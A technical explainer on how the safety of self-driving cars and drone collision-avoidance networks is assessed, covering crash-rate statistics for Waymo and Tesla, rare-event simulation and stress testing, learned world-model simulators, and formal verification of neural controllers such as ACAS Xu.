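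The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the odds have to improve by a factor of 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate and ε is the goal. A 2.1-fold improvement takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a 171-fold improvement, which takes 476 million miles.

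The reduction in required miles therefore comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety monitors without learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. With these beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the goal itself. To claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, whereas a conventional Bayesian calculation that starts from a flat distribution needs 1.2 billion.

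### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless operation in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with a benchmark, its estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
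|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's own | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated vehicles. For the benchmark, it divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles such vehicles drove on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Counting vehicles rather than crashes makes the comparison fair, because a robotaxi fleet registers a crash each time one of its cars is in one. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would make robotaxis look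 almost twice as bad as they are.

Waymo then adjusts the benchmark in two ways. People crash more often in dense districts, so it weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and reporting rates may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct for underreporting in its figures for serious injuries and airbags.

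The rounded rates don't show how few serious crashes there were. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 such crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482), and Waymo's cars had 3, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

The count is small enough that chance could have affected it. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when independent events happen at a constant average rate. Three or more serious crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average over this distance were 0.62, and three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.77. These averages give a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, which is 85% to 99% below the benchmark. Chance variation in the crash count therefore cannot explain the gap, though the interval does not account for errors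 in the benchmark.

The count of serious crashes could still rise. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report does, and marks a case "unknown" when it cannot get the report before publication. Two late additions would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported 94% over 220 million. At the current benchmark rate, both percentages correspond to about three crashes. The reduction apparently rose from 92% to 95% because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without a serious crash. That is a good result for those miles, but weak evidence that the cars are getting better.

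Waymo (2026) calls the data "unequivocal" in its publicity and says that at least 841 people avoided injury. On the company's data page, 841 is the difference between the roughly 1,024 injury crashes that the benchmark predicts for human drivers and the roughly 183 that Waymo's cars had. About 330 of the predicted crashes come from the correction for under-reporting.

### How much depends on the benchmark

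Waymo designed this comparison, supplied the mileage and employs most of the researchers who developed the method. It replies that the method has passed peer review at scientific journals, that the crash reports are public and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders have done a similar calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, events on private land, manual driving and trivial contacts such as a parking gate touching a car, they had 736 crashes. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. This method deals with under-reporting by discarding minor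 robotaxi crashes instead of adding estimated human ones. Only 22% of the crashes met this test, even with the doubtful cases included.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement about reporting is subjective, and they still depended on Waymo for the mileage.

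The results by city differ more. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction, and only 35% for crashes of all severities. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate for all severities was 3% above the human rate, though over few miles. The San Francisco results differ mainly because the two analyses use different benchmarks. Waymo assumes that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo's correction for under-reporting explains part of this difference, but without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive.

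Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because a taxi that drives downtown all day should not be compared with commuters on quiet suburban roads. But the size of its advantage depends heavily on that choice. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own injury rate, 0.67, with the overall IIHS benchmark of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower, even though it includes minor injuries that police did not record. The two figures also cover different periods.

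Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a predicted 169, and those 88 make up almost half of all their injury crashes. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS sample, another driver ran into the Waymo car 13 times, and the Waymo car ran into another vehicle twice. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% below human drivers' rate, but that difference could be due to chance.

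Empty cars complicate the injury figures because their crashes put fewer people at risk. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes with an empty car caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied car. Waymo responds that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag point is persuasive because the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes and involves no correction for under-reporting.

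Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Cruise's 2023 paper *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* presented a narrower benchmark, a crash rate for human ride-hail drivers based on 5.6 million miles of driving data that General Motors had helped two university institutes collect. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. Insurance claims also partly reflect who was at fault, which Waymo leaves out of its crash counts because it considers fault a legal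 question. Even if Waymo's cars beat any of these averages, that would not settle whether they are safe enough.

The comparison still leaves some driving conditions unmatched. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, so this difference does not show that they see badly in the dark. If they do drive more at night, the missing adjustment works against Waymo, because human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in it.

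### Deaths and freeways

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they do not show that its cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, and the rule of three applies only if Waymo's cars had none. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. That death counts even though the Waymo car was blameless, because the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. With one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, which gives 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. With two deaths it would be 2.3, about twice the human rate.

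Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a conclusion about deaths and says it will publish a separate comparison when it has enough. For now it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. A rare fault that appears only at high speed could add deaths while barely changing the number of injuries.

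The record includes little high-speed driving. Waymo compares crashes only on surface streets because it has driven few freeway miles, and the IIHS study covers a period before Waymo's driverless cars used freeways. The reductions above therefore do not apply to the roads from which California barred the cars in November 2026.

### Software that changes while the miles accumulate

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo's total combines miles from every software release since its driverless service began. A new release can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed, as the August 2025 update did with school buses. The crash statistics would not have revealed that fault either, because they don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They leave out most of the incidents in closed freeway lanes for the same reason.

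Waymo replies that splitting the record by release would leave too few miles in each part for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of safety technologies such as automatic braking. It also uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a release is ready.

The loss of miles matters more for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general. In March 2026 the fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, so a release that ran on every car for four weeks would cover about 16 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, the rule of three would put its serious-crash rate below 0.19 per million miles, barely under the human benchmark of 0.21. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes in the same distance, so a release as bad as they are would stand out within weeks. Waymo could therefore publish injury rates for individual releases, or at least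 for groups of them.

Conservative Bayesian inference can carry over part of the evidence gathered before a software update. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. Its maker then updates the software. If an assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the car must drive another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it must drive about 170 million, more than the first version did. The method has to allow for the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not, which miles driven with the old version cannot rule out.

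The same reasoning applies to a new city or season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car with unchanged software that goes from winter to summer driving. Weather and traffic data give the assessor 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 200 summer scenarios without a failure support the safety claim with 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

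These methods require developers to state how confident they are that a change did no harm. Waymo's pooled record contains no such figure. Waymo's strong results over several years and many releases are good evidence that its process usually produces safe software, but much weaker evidence that the current release is safe.

### Tesla's smaller record

Tesla's record supports far fewer conclusions. Electrek, reporting on the IIHS study in 2026, put the company's total at 380,000 miles without human supervision, about a seven-hundredth of Waymo's. Human drivers would have had one or two injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate. Even if Tesla's cars had none, the 95% upper bound on their injury crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, twice the human rate, so only a very bad record could be conclusive over so few miles.

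Tesla bases its main safety claims on miles driven under human supervision. In late 2025 it reported that North American customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The supervisor watches the road and takes over when necessary, so the figure reflects the software and the person together. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car on American roads.

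Critics looked instead at the robotaxi service that Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. By early 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, in what critics estimated to be 800,000 miles of driving, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often.

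This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because companies have to report contacts that most drivers would never mention. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were worth reporting to the police, as in the IIHS sample, about 3 of the 14 would remain, or 3.8 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06. But the true share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025 and no longer collects many of the most trivial contacts. Based on the available numbers, Tesla's supervised robotaxis could be about as safe as human drivers or considerably less safe.

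Descriptions of the crashes would narrow this down, but Tesla had NHTSA withhold them as confidential business information. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how missing detail affects assessments of a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous action, but a coarse log records only that it failed. They proved bounds on how much confidence each kind of log can support, and found that assessors who make cautious assumptions to compensate for the missing detail can still be too optimistic about the software.

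Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to prohibit companies from redacting whole crash descriptions. They also recommend that every operator report its mileage by month and location, with and without a human supervisor. No national rule requires this, and Waymo was the only company whose published mileage was detailed enough for them to calculate a crash rate.

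## How are rare failures found before deployment?

Developers look for faults in simulation first, because a computer can run thousands of drives at once and nobody gets hurt in a crash. But crashes are rare in a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated about 234 million 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, and the car crashed in about 37 of them.

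An estimated failure rate becomes more precise as the simulation produces more failures. If each run fails with a small probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and the estimate of p has a typical relative error of 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore takes 100 failures, or 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that even for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, an error of 1% takes 10 million runs.

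### Scenario catalogues and altered replays

Developers can skip uneventful driving and test only chosen situations, called scenarios. A scenario describes a road, its conditions, the road users on it and what they do over time. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) mentions CommonRoad, a public collection of scenarios for testing the software that plans a car's path.

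Engineers used to write most scenarios by hand, but language models can now draft them. Zheng and colleagues describe two such tools. TARGET translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result and turns it into simulator tests. SAFE does the same with accident reports, including their road sketches.

Both sources have gaps. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) points out that crash databases record the mistakes of human drivers. Software can make different ones. A crash database is unlikely to have suggested Waymo's school-bus defect. A test based on school-bus law might have revealed it, but only if the test continued after the car had correctly stopped.

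Engineers can also replay a recorded event with changes. In Waymo's learned simulator, they can send the car along a different route, move other road users, change the traffic lights, or type an instruction that turns a clear noon into a foggy night. Waymo built the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos, so it can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received.

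Someone still has to choose the right scene and decide what counts as a pass. Waymo's example scenes from February 2026 include a flooded cul-de-sac, but two months later one of its cars drove into a flooded road.

### Importance sampling

A catalogue can reveal failures but not how often they would happen in traffic. Importance sampling estimates this frequency by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. If a situation x has probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and engineers simulate it with probability q(x), they count each failure in that situation as P(x)/q(x) of a failure. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to cars that change lanes in front of the car under test.

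Suppose a car fails once in a million drives, always when another driver cuts in sharply. Engineers make these cut-ins a thousand times more common, so the car now fails once in a thousand drives. In 100,000 drives they see about 100 failures and count each as 1/1000 of a failure. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 100,000, which is one in a million. Its typical error is about 10%, the same as they would get from 100 million ordinary drives.

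### How the wrong emphasis hides a failure

The car may also fail in a way that the engineers don't know about. Suppose it misses cyclists who emerge from behind a van, and this also causes one failure in a million ordinary drives. The engineers made this situation a thousand times rarer when they shifted the simulation towards cut-ins, so it now causes one failure in a billion simulated drives. They have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing such a failure in their 100,000 drives. They will almost certainly report a failure rate of one in a million with an error of 10%, when the true rate is two in a million.

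If the cyclist failure occurs, its weight of 1,000 raises the estimated rate to about 1 in 100. Over many repetitions of the test, these rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, but almost every test in this example gives the wrong answer.

Arief and colleagues proved that this can happen without warning in the results. In their example, a system fails when a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is above a high threshold or below a low one, and the tester samples only around the high threshold. The estimate settles near the probability of the high failures alone, and the usual measure of its error looks reassuring. With thresholds of 4 and −3, for instance, the true failure probability is about 0.0014, but the tester would report about 0.00003, because a sample below −3 would turn up about once in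 a trillion tries.

They instead estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a neural network on a first batch of results to mark out a region that contains all the failures and perhaps some safe cases, then measure the probability of that whole region. The bound is guaranteed only if every input more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is plausible for the gap left by a car that cuts in, since a shorter gap is harder to handle, but less so for a vision network, which may miss a pedestrian at one brightness and detect the same pedestrian in dimmer light.

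### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works well only if the tester has some idea of where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to look for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

At each step of a simulated encounter, the algorithm chooses the disturbances, in this case how the pilots fly when they have no instruction from ACAS X. It receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbances' likelihood. At the end it gets a bonus if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, or a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total goes to a likely path that ends in a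 near-collision. Without the likelihood term, the search could return useless cases, such as an oncoming car that swerves across the road too late for anyone to avoid it.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so the pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from the others and none moved out of the way, a problem the developers already knew about and were addressing.

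These percentages are not accident rates, because Lee and colleagues started from encounters that were likely to end badly. They judged many of the resulting flight paths extremely unlikely in service, and some required pilots to manoeuvre far more aggressively than usual.

The same method can compare two systems by rewarding the search algorithm when one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, the search found ten in which ACAS X had a near-collision but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When the researchers reversed the roles, it found 22 in which only TCAS had a near-collision. A car company could use this comparison to look for situations that a new release handles worse than the old one, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses.

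*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by reward. This found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier search algorithm, with less computation. For drones, *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a search that places obstacles along a flight path. Because the flight simulator is slow, a neural network trained on more than 2,500 simulated obstacle layouts predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. Such a network can wrongly predict that a dangerous layout is safe, and the search may then skip it.

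### Simulated traffic that learns to challenge a car

Feng and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling. Their simulated drivers usually behaved like drivers in recorded traffic. Ten times a second, each driver could change lanes or choose one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. At critical moments, a neural network set the probability that the most threatening nearby car would make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

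The researchers changed so few steps because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all its steps. If a tester doubled the probability of the chosen move at each of 100 steps, the drive would have a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the estimate would depend on a handful of drives with much larger weights. The rarity of crashes also makes it hard for the network to learn, so the researchers discarded the steps in which no crash was near, more than 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

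In the altered traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of drives, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After reweighting, the crash rate agreed with the one from the 234 million ordinary drives. Estimating this rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives in the altered traffic instead of 190 million in ordinary traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was smaller than the increase in crash frequency because the crashes in the altered traffic had unequal weights, so this precision required nearly 300 of them, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic.

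The researchers also trained a version whose network learned from drives it controlled itself. This version produced more and more crashes during training but underestimated the true crash rate. A rising number of crashes in testing is therefore no evidence that the test covers every way of crashing.

They then drove a real Lincoln sedan with the open-source driving software Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual cars. The estimated crash rates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. In ordinary traffic, this would have taken a calculated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. Nobody could run that many on a track, so these two results lack the independent check that the simulated results had. The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not the weather.

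### Simulators learned from driving data

The 2023 test used learned traffic. Developers have since built simulators, often called world models, that learn to generate the whole scene. The driving software receives generated camera images and chooses an action, and the model then generates what the cameras would show next. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a model that produces images for seven cameras four times a second on two graphics processors, so a car at 20 m/s moves 5 metres between images.

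A world model has to show the right consequences of the car's actions, and realistic pictures don't guarantee that. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) had two openly available models, Vista and Epona, simulate manoeuvres such as curves, starts and stops. They then used another network to identify the manoeuvre in each video.

| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
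|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Same, with more weight on motion | 52 | 86 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista made more realistic video than Epona but followed commands less well. Both models matched more than the 12.5% of commands expected from random choice, so they do respond to commands. But a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay takes three seconds to stop. Vista's simulated car drifts out of tolerance well before then, and Epona's is close to the limit. The measuring network also adds error, averaging 0.77 metres on real videos.

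Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. World models learn mostly from recordings of people driving normally, which contain few examples of what follows a strange or dangerous action. Software that is about to cause a crash may take such an action, making the simulator least reliable in the situations that are most important to test.

Researchers have proposed five levels of trust for world models. At the first level, the video looks plausible, and at the second, the scene also responds to commands. At the third, the model comes with stated conditions and a time span within which its responses match reality, and it rejects tests outside those limits. At the fourth, testers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the driving software. At the fifth, simulated results have predicted real ones within the stated conditions, and the researchers would accept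 simulated results as safety evidence only at this level. Two world models, Vista and Epona, passed the second level, but the researchers tested only part of the third.

Company simulators may do better, but outsiders cannot run the same tests on them without access to the models. Waymo published videos from its world model in February 2026 without a measured comparison with road events. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measures how planning software's output changes when real camera images are replaced with a simulator's version of them. The end of the software's four-second path moved by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99% of images. This is close agreement on average, but the remaining 1% could include most of the dangerous moments.

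Software can learn to exploit the errors of the simulator it trains in, so testing it in the same simulator can make it look safer than it is. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that driving software became safer after training in the company's learned simulator, but the 1,000 test scenes also ran in simulation. The improvement still needs to be confirmed in a different simulator or on a real car.

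### Where simulation and reality part

A simulation gives false confidence if it is easier than the road, and false alarms if it produces failures that would not happen there. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of this problem. Only 61 of them used more than one kind of measurement, such as checking both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. Making simulated images look more like photographs does not by itself show that a car fails the same tests in simulation and on the road.

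When driving software is tested in simulation, realistic sensor data seems to matter more than realistic car physics, at least at small scale. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same software on a model car in indoor rooms and in a simulated copy of them. They also tested the real car with only simulated sensor data, and with real sensor data plus virtual obstacles. The last setup came closest to reproducing the failures of fully real tests. Errors in what the car sensed changed its behaviour more than errors in how it moved. Physics may matter more for a full-sized car at motorway speed, which depends more on its tyres and brakes.

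The other road users in a simulation also have to behave realistically. In many simulations, including the one in *Beyond the Benchmark*, they only replay their recorded paths, which can produce rear-end collisions that a real driver would have braked to avoid. Feng and colleagues' simulated drivers do react, but their behaviour comes from a statistical model of recorded traffic. The researchers call their crash rate unbiased because it matches the rate in this modelled traffic, so it is only as accurate for real roads as the model is.

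Testers can check a simulator by trying to reproduce its failures in the real world. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reproduced four of six simulated drone faults in field tests. The other two, which involved the drone's flight boundary and its emergency behaviour, had different outcomes in the field. Six faults are too few to establish a general rate, and this check can only expose simulated failures that don't happen in reality. To find failures that the simulator misses, testers have to start from real ones and see whether the simulator reproduces them. The Delft racing team's simulator, whose crash rates were unreliable, did poorly on such a comparison. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) lists turbulence, motor delays, sensor noise and reflected GPS signals among the effects that drone simulators leave out.

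According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a simulated drone may avoid an obstacle in some runs of a test and fail in others, especially in borderline cases. If an obstacle layout causes a crash in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all succeed.

### When a search finds nothing

Reproducing a failure on a real vehicle shows that the vehicle can fail. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but they could not tell whether none was possible or the search algorithm had missed it.

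Random simulation can put an upper bound on the crash rate. If a million randomly sampled simulated drives produce no crashes, the rule of three puts the crash rate in that simulator below three per million drives, with 95% confidence. A directed search gives no such bound unless its runs have known weights, because it does not sample them at random from traffic.

Some developers measure how much of the system their tests have exercised. For neural networks, an early proposal was to count how many artificial neurons the tests activate, but Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that activating more of them doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. They prefer to count the situations, rule violations and known types of failure that the tests have covered. This count is more relevant to safety, but it includes only situations that somebody has thought to list. Ruling out every failure in a stated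 set of situations requires a proof.

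## What can be proved about a neural network in a control loop?

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed formula, so it is possible to prove things about it. In most of the networks discussed here, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in the set. It may instead find a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement, or run out of time.

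### Bounds and cases

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the output ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − y) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(y − x), so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method bounds each term separately even though both depend on the same x and y. The first term reaches 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0, and the second only when x is 0 and y is 1, so they cannot both be 1 at once.

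Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is at least y, the second term is zero and the first is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the requirement holds. Cutting each input's range in half also works here, because interval bounds then give a maximum of 1 on each of the four resulting squares. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

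Better verifiers replace each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If x and y are between 0 and 1, applying this bound to both terms of ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) makes x and y cancel and gives 1, the true maximum, without any splitting. The bound is looser for ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1), where the true maximum is also 1 but the lines give 1.5, compared with 2 from intervals.

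The strongest tools combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. They first compute bounds with lines. If these are too loose, they pick a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative, treat the two possibilities as separate cases and compute the bounds again. In the worst case, each such neuron doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, the bounds often decide most cases before the tools have to split them further.

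### Following the loop step by step

To analyse a closed loop, a verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's output over that set, and applies the plant's equations to both. The result contains every state the system can be in one step later. Repeating the calculation gives the reachable set after each later step.

Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so most tools compute an over-approximation, which is a larger set that contains the exact one. If this larger set includes no collision, the system cannot collide within the steps covered. If it does include one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that collision.

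The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts up to 1 metre to either side of the lane centre, and at each step its controller steers it back by half its offset. The true offset is at most half a metre after one step and 1 millimetre after ten. An interval calculation represents the position as a range from −1 to 1 metre and the correction as a range from −0.5 to 0.5 metres. It leaves out the fact that the correction depends on the position, so adding the two ranges gives an offset of up to 1.5 metres after one step and 58 metres after ten.

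Tools limit this growth by tracking how the correction depends on the position, and by cutting the starting set into small pieces. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million pieces.

A proof that covers ten steps also does not guarantee safety at the eleventh. One way to cover all future steps is to find a set of safe states that the system cannot leave in a single step. If the system starts in that set, it stays there, so a proof about one step is enough. Finding such a set is often difficult, and so is proving that the network never drives the system out of it.

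### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on network verification has used ACAS Xu as its test case. ACAS Xu is the drone version of the ACAS X aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it orders turns instead of climbs and descents. Its designers stored the best advice for a large grid of encounters in a lookup table, which researchers then compressed about a thousandfold into neural networks.

They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous orders and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: no turn, a weak left or right turn, or a strong left or right turn.

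In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, an early verifier. They wrote ten properties, one of which requires a network to order a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, some took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools can now settle all 186 combinations of property and network within 116 seconds each. The properties hold in 139 combinations and fail in 47.

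Even if all 186 properties held, the drone could still collide. Each property concerns a single output, but an encounter lasts a minute or more, the advice can change every second, and the aircraft needs time to turn. Correcting the networks wherever they disagree with the lookup table would show only that they reproduce the table's advice, not that following it prevents collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They made the problem as easy as they could for the system by assuming that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone carried out every command exactly and immediately. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. The drone flew at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200. They defined a near-collision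 as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

They worked backwards from the near-collisions. They changed the system so that it rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. Each grid cell then has a single output, which a verifier can find by running the network once, however large or complicated the network is. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have produced the command that led there. They repeated this second by second until either no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were far enough apart to count as the start of an encounter.

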